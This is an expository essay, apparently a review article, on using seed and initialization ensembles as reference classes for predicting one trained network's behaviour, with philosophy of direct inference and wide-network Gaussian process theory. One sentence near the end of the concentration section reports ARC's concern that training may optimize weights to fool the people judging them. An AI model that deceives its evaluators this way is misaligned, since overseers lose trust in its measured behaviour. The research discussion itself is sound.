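# Random-initialization ensembles as reference classes for trained neural networks

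## Networks, random seeds and reference classes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights to random values, then changes them in small steps until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Different starting values would have led the same procedure to a somewhat different network. Engineers and theorists know a fair amount about the family of networks a procedure can produce, and they often use that knowledge to judge what one network will probably do. Whether this is justified depends on which of several meanings "probably" has.

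The claim "this network will probably misclassify this photograph" concerns fixed weights and fixed pixels. Running the photograph through the network gives the same label every time, and anyone can check whether that label is right. Language models usually add a random draw when they pick each word, but a user can switch that off. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports doing this to treat its models as deterministic functions. Once the weights and the input are fixed, the chance of an error is either 0 or 1. To give a probability in between, a speaker has to let something vary and say what it is.

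### What training does

The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, which consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. With two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) the whole function is

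M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

where x is the input, φ is the activation function and each W is a table of weights with one row per neuron. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define the network in this way for any number of layers.

Before training, a program draws each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0. A standard scheme for ReLU networks sets the variance to 2/n, where n is the width. Dividing by n keeps the signal about the same size from layer to layer. Each neuron adds up n products, so if its inputs have mean square q, the sum has variance n × (2/n) × q = 2q. ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, which halves the mean square back to q. Without the division, the mean square would grow at every layer by a factor proportional to the width.

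Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs on the examples are from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it. In practice, the examples are shuffled and each step uses a small batch of them. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch. Many settings of the weights give a low loss, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches.

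The seed is the set of random bits that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The user supplies a single number, which starts a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but is fully determined by that number (Bethard, 2022, *We need to talk about random seeds*).

### One recipe, many networks

van den Berg, Ramabhadran and Picheny (2016), in *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech*, drew the natural conclusion. Write r for the setup (the architecture, the algorithm and its settings) and s for the state of the generator. Training is then a function T(r, s) that returns one trained network. If nobody controls s, it becomes a hidden random variable, and to train a network is to draw a sample from a distribution of networks. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, make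 this distribution the main object of their textbook. For the language models that people now adapt to special tasks, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, describe a checkpoint, the saved weights of a trained network, as one sample from a recipe.

The initialization ensemble is the probability distribution from which a network's starting weights are drawn. A programmer specifies it in code, so researchers can calculate its properties, at least in principle. The run ensemble is the distribution of trained networks that one training recipe produces when only the seed varies. Researchers know much less about this distribution because nobody specifies it directly. To study it, they must either train many networks and count the outcomes, or work out mathematically what training does to the initialization ensemble.

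We can speak of chance even though T is a deterministic function, as we do with a coin toss, because T is extremely sensitive to its inputs. (T is not always quite deterministic. Bethard notes that the TensorFlow library has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors.) Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, reproduced an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to as much disagreement between two finished networks as a fresh seed does, although the effect depended on the length of training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with 300 million parameters, where varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gives nearly the full spread in the final loss.

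The seeds people use are hardly ever random. In a random sample of model cards, the documents that accompany published models, Choi and colleagues found that 110 of 198 listed a fixed seed. In 92 of those the seed was 42, usually because the training software sets it by default. It seems reasonable to treat seed 42 as an arbitrary draw as long as nobody picked it for its results. That assumption fails for two cards in the wider survey, which state that the publisher released the best of three seeds.

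### Three numbers for one claim

Jordan trained 60,000 networks of one design for 64 epochs each on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and varied only the seed. On average, the networks labelled 94.42% of the test pictures correctly, but 21,736 labelled picture 776 correctly and 38,264 did not. These figures apply to the claim about the photograph if "this network" is one of the 60,000 and "this photograph" is picture 776.

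| What varies | What the claim then means | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| The input, with the weights fixed | This network will probably mislabel a picture drawn at random from the test set | about 5.6% |
| The starting weights | An untrained network will probably mislabel picture 776 | 90% |
| The trained weights, across seeds | A network from this recipe will probably mislabel picture 776 | 63.8% |

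The claim is false in the first sense and true in the other two. The 5.6% is an average over the 60,000 networks, but the standard deviation of their scores was 0.15 percentage points, so nearly any of them would give about the same figure. The 63.8% was obtained by counting, and the 90% can be derived without an experiment. If the weights that lead to the ten outputs all come independently from one distribution, the labels are equally likely and each comes up in a tenth of the draws.

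Each reading drops part of the original claim: the particular photograph when the input varies, and the particular network when the weights vary. Someone with picture 776 and a trained network on disk probably means the third reading, but the 63.8% would be the same for all 60,000 networks, including the 21,736 that get the picture right.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in more recent language models. Accuracy at a given model size was generally consistent from seed to seed, but two seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers.

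Statistical physics distinguishes annealed averages, which run over random draws of the weights, from quenched averages, which run over inputs with one network's weights held fixed. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) showed that the two can differ greatly even in untrained networks, using photographs of dogs and cats and two network designs. Over many initializations, both designs label a given photograph "dog" half the time, by symmetry. A single network with the smooth activation function tanh and average pooling (which replaces neighbouring values by their mean) also tended to split the photographs evenly. With ReLU and max pooling (which keeps only the largest of the neighbouring values), a single network most often labelled either all or none of the photographs "dog".

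For multilayer perceptrons with random Gaussian inputs, Francazi and colleagues explained why. In the limit of infinite width, each output's values over the inputs follow a bell curve. The curve's spread is nearly the same for every draw of the weights, but its centre is random. Let d be the centre of the "dog" output minus the centre of the "cat" output, and let σ be the standard deviation, over the inputs, of the difference between the two outputs. One network then labels a share Φ(d/σ) of the inputs "dog", where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If d stays small compared with σ across initializations, the share stays close to Φ(0), which is one half. If d ranges widely compared with σ, the share is near 0 in some networks and near 1 in others, but its average over networks is still one half.

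In a follow-up, *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) found that the position of normalization layers, which rescale the signal inside a network, can change a design's split from lopsided to even. When the layers come after the activation function, the split is consistently close to even. In the lopsided designs, the favoured label changes at random with the initialization. An even split is therefore the average of such an ensemble, but it is not typical in the sense of being a value that most members have. Anyone who predicted an even split for a single network from the annealed figure of 50% alone would nearly always be wrong.

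### From the family to the member

Across 60,000 networks, the error rate on picture 776 is 63.8%. Concluding that one of those networks has a 63.8% chance of error on the picture is a further step, which philosophers of probability call direct inference. Direct inference uses a frequency or probability in a set of cases, called the reference class, to assign a probability to a single member. An insurer does the same when pricing a driver's policy from the accident record of other drivers of the same age, with that age group as the reference class.

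Every network belongs to many reference classes. Suppose somebody tests one of Jordan's networks on another picture, number 796, and it gives the right label. The network now belongs to a narrower class, the 36,392 networks that got picture 796 right. Of these, 13,103 also got picture 776 right, so its chance of mislabeling picture 776 is 64.0%, compared with 63.8% before the test. Other information can change an estimate much more. Choi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, to detect invented answers, and about one run in five fell below the required score. Several of these scored near chance level, while most runs scored about 0.97 out of 1. The one-in-five failure rate matters to a customer about to receive a model from a new run, but a customer who has already measured 0.97 on the same evaluation data no longer needs it.

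The class can also be too narrow from the start. Bethard objects to comparing two architectures by varying only the seed. He argues that the family of models an architecture can yield includes every choice of learning rate and other settings, and that the seeds cover only "a small biased slice" of it. Choi and colleagues deliberately keep to a narrow class. Their recipe fixes the base model, the data, the procedure and its settings, the software and the policy on randomness, so the same procedure on new data counts as a new recipe. They do this because, in their experiments, a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs once they adapted it to a related one.

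The philosopher John Pollock worked out rules for when more specific knowledge cancels a direct inference. The inference is much safer in some ensembles because of concentration, which means that a quantity's spread shrinks until nearly every member has nearly the same value.

### Why anyone wants such probabilities

If testing could settle every question about a network, its owner would have little need to draw inferences from an ensemble. For the largest models, there are two obstacles to such testing.

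The first is that developers and researchers mostly train such models once. *Pythia* (2023), a public suite of language models for research, contains one copy of each model because 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million US dollars in computing. van der Wal and colleagues later added nine seeds at each of five sizes, but stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost, while the largest Pythia model has 12 billion. *SPICE* (2026), a recent pretraining study, still uses one seed per configuration and cites the same expense. Publishers of smaller models also rarely report more than one run. Of the 300 fine-tuned language models whose cards Choi and colleagues surveyed, three came with results from multiple runs, and none came with a failure rate.

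Estimating a failure rate by counting over runs also requires many of them. Choi and colleagues ran each of their 36 recipes 59 times. If a recipe truly fails in 5% of runs, there is about a 4.8% chance of seeing no failures in 59 runs, so 59 runs without a failure are only just enough to rule out a 5% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. A single run of a large model gives almost no information about its run ensemble, so beliefs about that ensemble have to come from theory or from smaller models.

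The other obstacle is that some failures occur on very few inputs. Wu and Hilton study the probability that a fixed model behaves in some unwanted way on an input drawn from a stated distribution. With n test inputs, a failure much rarer than 1 in n almost never shows up, so the tester sees zero failures whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton allowed each of their estimation methods 65,536 runs of the model. Testing that many random inputs would catch a failure with probability 1 in 100,000 about half the time, and one with probability 1 in a billion about once in 15,000 attempts. To get the true rates for comparison, they needed about 4.3 billion inputs per case, on models with at most four layers.

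Such failures matter because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, heavy use makes low-probability events eventually certain. At a failure rate of 1 in 100 million, a billion requests produce ten failures on average. Wu and Hilton add that a change in the inputs can make rare failures common, especially when an adversary is looking for them.

The probability of a rare failure is a quenched quantity, meaning that it is a property of one network. When testing cannot measure it, the alternative is to calculate it from the weights. Wu and colleagues do a similar calculation for a network's average output. Their method takes one network's weights as input, but their proof bounds its error only on average over Gaussian random weights. Anyone who relies on that bound for a single network, especially a trained one, has to make a direct inference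 from the initialization ensemble.

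## When a frequency in an ensemble supports a claim about one network

The laws of probability alone do not justify direct inference. Even if 63.8% of a recipe's networks mislabel picture 776, some narrower group of those networks could mislabel it at any rate from 0% to 100%. Applying the 63.8% to one network therefore requires an extra rule and an account of when that rule fails. Pollock (2007) offers both in *Probable Probabilities*.

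### Pollock's rules

Pollock distinguishes indefinite probabilities, which concern a kind of thing, from definite probabilities, which concern a single case. The chance that a car of a certain make has a defective door lock is indefinite, and the chance that the car outside has one is definite. If a mechanic finds that the lock on this car is defective, the definite probability rises to 1 and the indefinite one stays the same. Likewise, running picture 776 through one network shows what that network does with it but doesn't change the 63.8%.

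Pollock's indefinite probabilities are nomic probabilities. The nomic probability of F given G, written prob(F/G), is the proportion of physically possible Gs (those the laws of nature allow) that are Fs. Pollock counts possible cases because there may be too few actual ones. If somebody tosses a fair coin once and then destroys it, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, but the chance of heads was one half. A developer who trains a large model only once has the same problem. Jordan's 60,000 networks are a sample from the possible runs of one recipe, so the 63.8% is an estimate of a nomic probability.

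In direct inference, if we know that c is a G and that prob(F/G) = r, we may take r as the definite probability that c is an F, provided nothing else we know about c bears on the matter. The inference is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable on present information but more information can cancel it. A related rule, the statistical syllogism, leads from a high probability to plain belief. If prob(F/G) is above one half, c's being a G is a reason to believe that c is an F, and the higher the probability, the stronger the reason.

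Pollock defends direct inference with a counting argument. If a share r of a set's members are F, then among its subsets of a given relative size, the proportion in which the share of Fs is close to r approaches 1 as the set grows. So if we learn that a member of a large set also belongs to a narrower class, and we know nothing about how common F is in that class, we should expect the share there to be about r. In Pollock's example, a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland has a 7% chance of an accident within a year, and learning that his girlfriend is called Martha should not change that figure. The random seed in a training script, such as 42, seems to be the same kind of detail.

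This defence gives every subset equal weight, but the classes people ask about are not a random selection of subsets. Pollock concedes this point for a simpler rule, which sets an unknown probability at one half. People usually ask how F relates to G because they suspect a connection, and that suspicion defeats the rule. Engineers likewise tend to single out a group of networks because they think it behaves differently.

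On this account, a direct inference is cancelled by a subset defeater (Pollock's term is subproperty defeat). If c belongs to a narrower class H inside G, and we know that F has a different probability in H, we must drop the inference from G and may use the one from H. The customer who has measured a score of 0.97 on a fine-tuned model has such a defeater for the inference from the recipe's one-in-five failure rate.

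Unless we restrict which classes count, this rule can defeat every direct inference. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a dachshund called Flint. To estimate Flint's chance of living twelve years, one could use the class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before twelve. This class is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach that age. We can do the same with any of Jordan's networks. The error rate on picture 776 is at most 1 in 21,736 if we group the network with the 21,736 that label the picture correctly, and almost 100% if we group it with the 38,264 that get it wrong.

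Pollock rules out such classes by requiring F to be projectible with respect to G. Roughly, this means finding F in the Gs examined so far gives a reason to expect it in other Gs. The idea comes from Nelson Goodman's work on induction, and Pollock admits that nobody has a good analysis of it, so in practice we have to rely on judgement. For example, "networks trained with a high learning rate" looks like an acceptable class, unlike a list of networks that someone compiled by looking at the answers.

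### Narrow classes and overlapping ones

Hans Reichenbach's classic advice is to choose the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. As Thorn explains, this gives no answer when two classes overlap. Suppose that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live for twelve years, that dachshunds are both, and that there are no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such a case. The approach that Thorn associates with Henry Kyburg still allows us to conclude that the probability of a dachshund living for twelve years is between 0.4 and 0.6.

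Pollock thinks that we can often do better if we know the overall rate. His example is a disease with two tests, but the same numbers could describe training runs. Suppose that 10% of a recipe's runs fail, but 40% fail among those with an early jump in the loss, and 40% among those with unusually large weights. One run shows both signs. The odds of failure are 1 to 9 overall and 6 to 9 for a run with either sign, so each sign multiplies the odds by six. Together they give odds of 36 to 9, or a probability of 80%, whereas choosing either class alone would give 40%. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent among the runs that fail, and also among those that succeed. Pollock argues that we may presume independence until we have evidence against it. That presumption looks weak here, because one fault in a training run could easily cause both signs.

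Reichenbach's advice also has a problem with very narrow classes. The narrowest class that contains Flint is Flint alone, and the frequency of any property in that class is 0 or 1. If narrower classes always take priority, we have to use this one, and we can't make any useful inference about Flint.

Kyburg's remedy was to state each frequency as an interval. A narrower class then defeats a broader one only if the broader class's interval does not fit inside the narrower class's interval. Suppose 25% of Californians have a university degree, and we know only that the figure for southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. The 25% lies within that range, so we may still apply it to a southern Californian. A class with a single unexamined member has an interval from 0 to 1, which contains every other interval, so the class defeats no broader one. Thorn argues that Kyburg's condition, like Pollock's,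 still allows some inferences that it should block, and he proposes a stricter version.

These rules all use frequencies, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main alternative interpretations of probability face the same problem. The classical interpretation counts equally likely cases, so its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The propensity interpretation assigns a chance to a type of experimental set-up, and any single trial belongs to many types. Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. If those only have to be consistent with one another, no class has to be chosen, but then there is no basis in the theory for preferring a sensible forecast to an absurd one. If they also have to match known frequencies, somebody must decide which frequencies. Hájek accepts that some versions of each interpretation avoid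 the problem, but argues that those versions leave it unclear why anyone should let such probabilities guide their decisions.

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. The chance that a network mislabels picture 776 is about 63.8% given that it came from Jordan's recipe, and either 0 or 1 given its exact weights. Both statements are true, and there is no further question about what the probability "really" is. But Hájek concedes that this leaves open which conditional probability to act on.

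Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who estimates many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. These methods might help a company that fine-tunes thousands of small models, but they do not solve the problem for a developer making a prediction about one very large model.

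### When the weights are known

The initialization ensemble avoids some of these difficulties because, for an untrained network, the initialization code specifies both the reference class and the probabilities within it. An insurer, by contrast, has to decide which drivers to group together and estimate their accident rates from records.

But besides the line of code, the owner of a network has a file with the exact weights, and those weights pick out a class with one member. Under Pollock's theory this matters more for networks than for dogs. Pollock defines the definite probability that c is an F as the proportion of possible worlds consistent with everything the reasoner knows in which c is an F. Flint has fleas in only some of those worlds, so the proportion can take any value, even though the class contains only Flint. A network with stated weights gives picture 776 the same label in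 every possible world, because the label follows by arithmetic. Once the owner knows the weights and the pixels, the definite probability is therefore 0 or 1, even if the owner hasn't done the arithmetic.

Kyburg's rule leads to a different answer. Until somebody runs the picture through the network, the owner knows only that the error rate in the one-member class is between 0 and 1, so the 63.8% still applies. After the run, the owner knows the exact rate, which replaces the 63.8%. On this view, the probability depends on what the owner has worked out as well as on the information in the file.

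### Reasoners with limited computation

One can defend such probabilities by tying them explicitly to a reasoner who cannot work everything out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues did their work, takes this approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes subjective probability as the best guess that a smart gambler with limited computing power would make about a fact, including a mathematical one. Such a gambler can give a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of π is even, although the digit is fixed and a computer could find it.

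This makes little practical difference for picture 776, because running the network on it takes a fraction of a second, and afterwards the gambler no longer needs the 63.8%. But if a failure is too rare for testing to reveal its rate, the gambler's guess may remain the best available for as long as the model is in use.

The objection is that a probability of this kind is a fact about the reasoner. Two people with the same file but different computers can arrive at different probabilities without either being wrong about the network. ARC accepts that reasonable people can disagree about some of these judgements. If a model's owner puts the chance of a dangerous failure at 1%, the number partly reflects how little the owner has been able to examine, and an attacker who has already searched the model for failures may know of one.

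In a related argument about medicine, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat the probability for an individual patient as a credence, or degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this leaves the real problem unsolved, which is deciding which objective considerations to use. The reply applies to the gambler too. Many facts about a network are easy to compute, such as the size of the weights in each layer or the share of hidden units that never switch on. Each puts the network into a narrower class, possibly with a different failure rate, and the gambler still has to choose among the classes.

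Limited computation explains why the probability need not be 0 or 1, but it does not determine the value. I would not call the value meaningless, since it can be tested over many cases. A gambler who says 63.8% for each of Jordan's networks will be right about the overall error rate, but there is no comparable check for a single network.

### Concentration

Much of this difficulty disappears when the quantity in question hardly varies from one network to another. A small example contains both a quantity that behaves this way and one that does not. Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output:

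f(x) = (1/√n) × [a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ·x)].

Here x is an input vector of length 1, wᵢ is the list of weights leading into hidden unit i, and wᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Because x has length 1, each wᵢ·x also has a standard normal distribution.

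The mean squared activation is the average of ReLU(wᵢ·x)² over the n hidden units. For a standard normal variable z, ReLU(z)² equals z² when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean is half the mean of z², or 0.5. The mean of ReLU(z)⁴ is likewise half the mean of z⁴, or 1.5, so the variance of ReLU(z)² is 1.5 − 0.5² = 1.25. The average of n independent terms has variance 1.25/n, so the standard deviation of the mean squared activation across random networks is √(1.25/n).

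With 1,000 hidden units, the standard deviation is about 0.035. Roughly 95% of such networks have a mean squared activation between 0.43 and 0.57, and only about one in 200 is more than 0.1 away from 0.5. With 10,000 units, a deviation of 0.1 would be nearly nine standard deviations. We can therefore say that a particular wide network probably has a mean squared activation near 0.5 while knowing almost nothing else about it.

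The output itself is different. Each term aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) has mean 0 and variance 1 × 0.5. Adding n of them gives a variance of 0.5n, and dividing the sum by √n brings the variance back to 0.5, whatever the width. The standard deviation is about 0.71 for ten hidden units and for ten million. Reversing the sign of every aᵢ reverses the sign of the output and gives an equally likely set of weights, so positive and negative outputs are equally common. Making the network wider tells us nothing more about the sign. (It does make the distribution of the output approach a bell curve, which is the start of the Gaussian process theory of wide networks.)

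The difference comes from the scaling. Dividing a sum of n independent terms by n makes its spread shrink in proportion to 1/√n, while dividing by √n keeps the spread constant as n grows. Greater width therefore doesn't make every quantity in a random network predictable, and we have to check each one separately.

### When annealed and quenched averages agree

Many claims about a network concern its behaviour over a range of inputs. For these claims, we need to know when we can use an annealed average in place of a quenched one. For a quantity g(θ, x) that depends on the weights θ and the input x, the annealed average at x is the mean over θ, and the quenched average for θ is the mean over x.

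If we average the quenched averages over all networks, we get the same number as if we average the annealed averages over all inputs, because the order of averaging makes no difference. The two kinds of average therefore always agree for the ensemble as a whole. They agree for a single network when the quenched average varies little from network to network, and its variance is

Var_θ(quenched average) = mean over pairs x, x′ of Cov_θ(g(θ, x), g(θ, x′)),

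where x and x′ are two inputs drawn independently. The covariance on the right measures how far g at one input and g at the other rise and fall together as the weights change. It is small if g barely changes at all, as with the mean squared activation. It is also small if g changes a great deal but does so independently at different inputs.

The output of the ReLU network meets neither condition. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly in all directions in a high-dimensional space, so that two random inputs are nearly at right angles. Then w·x and w·x′ are nearly independent, and the covariance of the two outputs is close to 1/(2π), or about 0.16, which is the square of the mean of ReLU(z). One network's average output over all inputs therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.40 around the annealed value of 0.

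| Quantity | Spread at n = 10 | Spread at n = 1,000 | Spread at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared activation at one input | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.0035 |
| Output at one input | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average output over all inputs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The spread in the last row arises because ReLU never returns a negative number, so a hidden unit can shift the output only in the direction set by the sign of aᵢ, whatever the input. This is a simple case of the lopsided guessing that Francazi and colleagues found. Within one wide network, the outputs have a variance of about 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34 around their own average. If that average is 0.4 above zero, which is one standard deviation across random networks, about 75% of inputs get a positive output. Roughly a third of random networks are at least that lopsided in either direction.

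The result changes if we replace ReLU with tanh. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the network's output for −x is minus its output for x. When x and −x are equally likely, every network gives a positive output to exactly half of the inputs. The annealed chance of a positive output at any one input is also one half, so the two averages agree exactly, even in a narrow network. But the output at a particular input is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Agreement between the averages therefore supports a claim about the share of inputs, while a claim about one input requires g to concentrate at that input.

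Wu and colleagues estimate a quenched average like the one in the table's last row. A method that ignored the weights would have to give the same answer, 0, for every ReLU network in our example, and its typical error would be about 0.4.

### Exceptions

Concentration also weakens the reference class problem, because a near-universal property can fail in most of a narrower class only if that class is rare. Suppose a share δ of the ensemble are exceptions, and we learn that our network belongs to a subclass making up a share s of the ensemble. Exceptions make up at most δ/s of that subclass, even if all of them fall in it. With 1,000 hidden units, about 0.5% of networks have a mean squared activation more than 0.1 away from 0.5. At most 5% of a subclass containing a tenth of all networks can be exceptions, but a subclass containing only 0.5% of all networks could consist entirely of them.

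A bound on an average supports a similar conclusion. If the mean squared error of an estimate over random weights is ε², then at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10ε, since otherwise their errors alone would push the mean above ε². Wu and colleagues prove a bound of this type, which does not identify which networks have errors that large.

Even a claim that holds with probability 1 can have exceptions. In Pollock's example, if x is a real number, then 2x is irrational with probability 1, because almost all real numbers are irrational. If x is one of the infinitely many rational numbers, the probability is 0. Someone who draws x at random can ignore these exceptions, but they matter a great deal if someone chose x because it was easy to write as a fraction.

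We may also see a network because someone selected it. If an engineer draws 1,000 random networks with 1,000 hidden units each and keeps the one with the largest mean squared activation, its value will usually be above 0.6. Choosing the best of several training runs has a similar effect on the measure used to compare them. Training changes the odds far more because it adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Jordan's trained networks are extreme outliers in accuracy within an initialization ensemble whose typical members perform at chance.

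Whether trained networks are exceptions in other respects depends on what training rewarded. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs a model will receive by sampling them, but it does not want to trust the model's weights in the same way, because gradient descent has heavily optimized the weights to look good to the people who judge them, and possibly to fool those people, while nothing has optimized the inputs in that way.

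## Wide networks before training: the Gaussian process limit

As a random network gets wider, the distribution of its output on a given input approaches a bell curve. In the limit of infinite width, we can also calculate the joint distribution of the outputs on several inputs, and from this work out how well we can predict a network's output on one input from its output on another.

### One hidden layer

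When the ReLU network with one hidden layer from the previous section receives k fixed inputs, such as k photographs, only its weights are random. Each hidden unit contributes a list of k numbers, one for each input. The numbers within a list depend on one another because they come from the same weights, but the lists from different units are independent and identically distributed. The network's k outputs are the sum of the lists from all n hidden units, divided by √n. By the central limit theorem, the joint distribution of these outputs approaches a Gaussian as n grows. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) credits this argument to Radford Neal's 1994 work.

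A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean (here 0) and its kernel determine it. The kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. For the network above, the kernel is the average of ReLU(w·x) × ReLU(w·x′) over random draws of w.

Across thousands of randomly initialized wide networks, the outputs on the same k photographs approximately follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A single network's outputs across many different photographs may or may not form a bell curve, depending on the photographs.

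### From layer to layer

In a deeper network, each layer repeats the step. Suppose the weights have variance σ_w² divided by the number of values entering the layer. Suppose also that each unit adds a random constant, its bias, with variance σ_b². Lee and colleagues give the kernel of the sums that the units compute before applying the activation function φ:

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)]

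Here d is the number of coordinates in an input. The pair (u, u′) is Gaussian with mean 0, variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′), and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′). Each kernel value therefore depends on the previous layer only through these three numbers.

Lee and colleagues derive this by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that every layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. In a real network all the widths are finite, so the deeper layers receive inputs that are only approximately Gaussian. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues prove in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that this error does not affect the limit, even when all the hidden layers grow together at different rates. Their proof covers any continuous activation function whose absolute value is at most c + m|u| for some constants c and m, which includes ReLU.

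If we hold the weights of the lower layers fixed and draw the next layer's weights from a Gaussian, that layer's sums are exactly Gaussian at any width, because each is a linear combination of Gaussian weights. Their covariance depends on the average of φ(u)φ(u′) over the units of the layer below. This average differs from one random network to another, but Lee and colleagues show that its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/width, so in the infinite-width limit it is the same for every network.

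As an example, take two inputs of equal length at an angle of 60°. Use ReLU with σ_b² = 0 and σ_w² = 2, and scale the inputs so that every sum has variance 1. The kernel value for the two inputs is then simply a correlation, which starts at cos 60° = 0.5. For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, and the correlation after the next layer is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π,

where θ is the angle whose cosine is the current correlation. With θ = π/3 this gives (0.866 + 1.047)/π ≈ 0.61.

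Each output is positive in half of all such networks, but the two outputs have the same sign in about 71% of them. Suppose we run a network on the first input and get an output of 1. Among networks with that output, the output on the second input has mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.79, so it is positive in about 78% of them. The measurement is a subset defeater for the original probability of 50%. In the Gaussian limit, we can calculate the new probability without collecting statistics on the narrower class.

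### What concentrates and what does not

For fixed inputs and a fixed number of layers, nearly every sufficiently wide random network has nearly the same value of:

- the mean squared activation in each hidden layer
- the average of φ(u)φ(u′) in each hidden layer, and therefore the angle between the layer's responses to two inputs
- the share of a layer's units whose sums are positive, which is about half (with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points at width 1,000)

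Width does not make the following predictable:

- the value of a particular hidden unit
- the network's output on a given input, including its sign
- whether the outputs on two given inputs have the same sign

Even the first list applies only if the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the weights. Someone who uses a network's weights to search for an unusual input may find one for which the layer averages are far from typical.

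### Finite width

At finite width, the output is a mixture of bell curves with slightly different spreads, because the variance set by the hidden layer differs from network to network. Such a mixture has heavier tails than a single bell curve. In our network with one hidden layer, that variance is the mean squared activation, which has mean 0.5 and variance 1.25/n. The output's kurtosis (its mean fourth power divided by the square of its mean square) is therefore

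3 × (0.25 + 1.25/n)/0.25 = 3 + 15/n,

compared with exactly 3 for a Gaussian. At width 1,000 it is 3.015.

*Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for networks of fixed depth with Gaussian weights. For one input, the total variation distance between the output's distribution and the Gaussian limit is at most a constant divided by n. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order, so the rate cannot be improved.

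A bound of this kind is useful for common events and nearly useless for rare ones. If the constant were 1, the Gaussian calculation for a network of width 10,000 could be wrong by up to 0.0001. That error hardly matters for an event with a probability of one half. But if the calculation gives a failure a probability of one in a billion, the bound allows the true probability to be 100,000 times larger.

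Convergence is harder to establish for several inputs at once. Favaro and colleagues proved a rate of 1/√n and conjectured that the true rate is 1/n. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, reports a later proof of the faster rate. For the whole function over a bounded region, Favaro and colleagues used a different measure of distance and obtained a bound proportional to n^(−1/8), so halving the bound requires 256 times the width. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) still describes the theory of convergence rates as less developed than that of the limit. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) extends the rates to Tensor Programs, which express a network's computation as a list of instructions.

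The limit does not require Gaussian weights. Celli proved a convergence rate of 1/√n for independent weights with enough finite moments, and notes that some heavy-tailed distributions, which lack those moments, lead to a non-Gaussian process. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) bounds the distance to the limit by replacing the weights with Gaussian ones, layer by layer. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives bounds that hold when the layer widths grow at arbitrary relative rates.

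### Depth relative to width

All these rates assume that the width grows while the depth stays fixed or grows far more slowly. In a deep ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, each layer multiplies the mean squared activation by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The logarithms of these factors add over L layers, so the logarithm of the mean squared activation has variance of about 5L/n. With ten layers of width 1,000, the mean squared activation typically varies by about 22% from network to network, compared with 7% after one layer.

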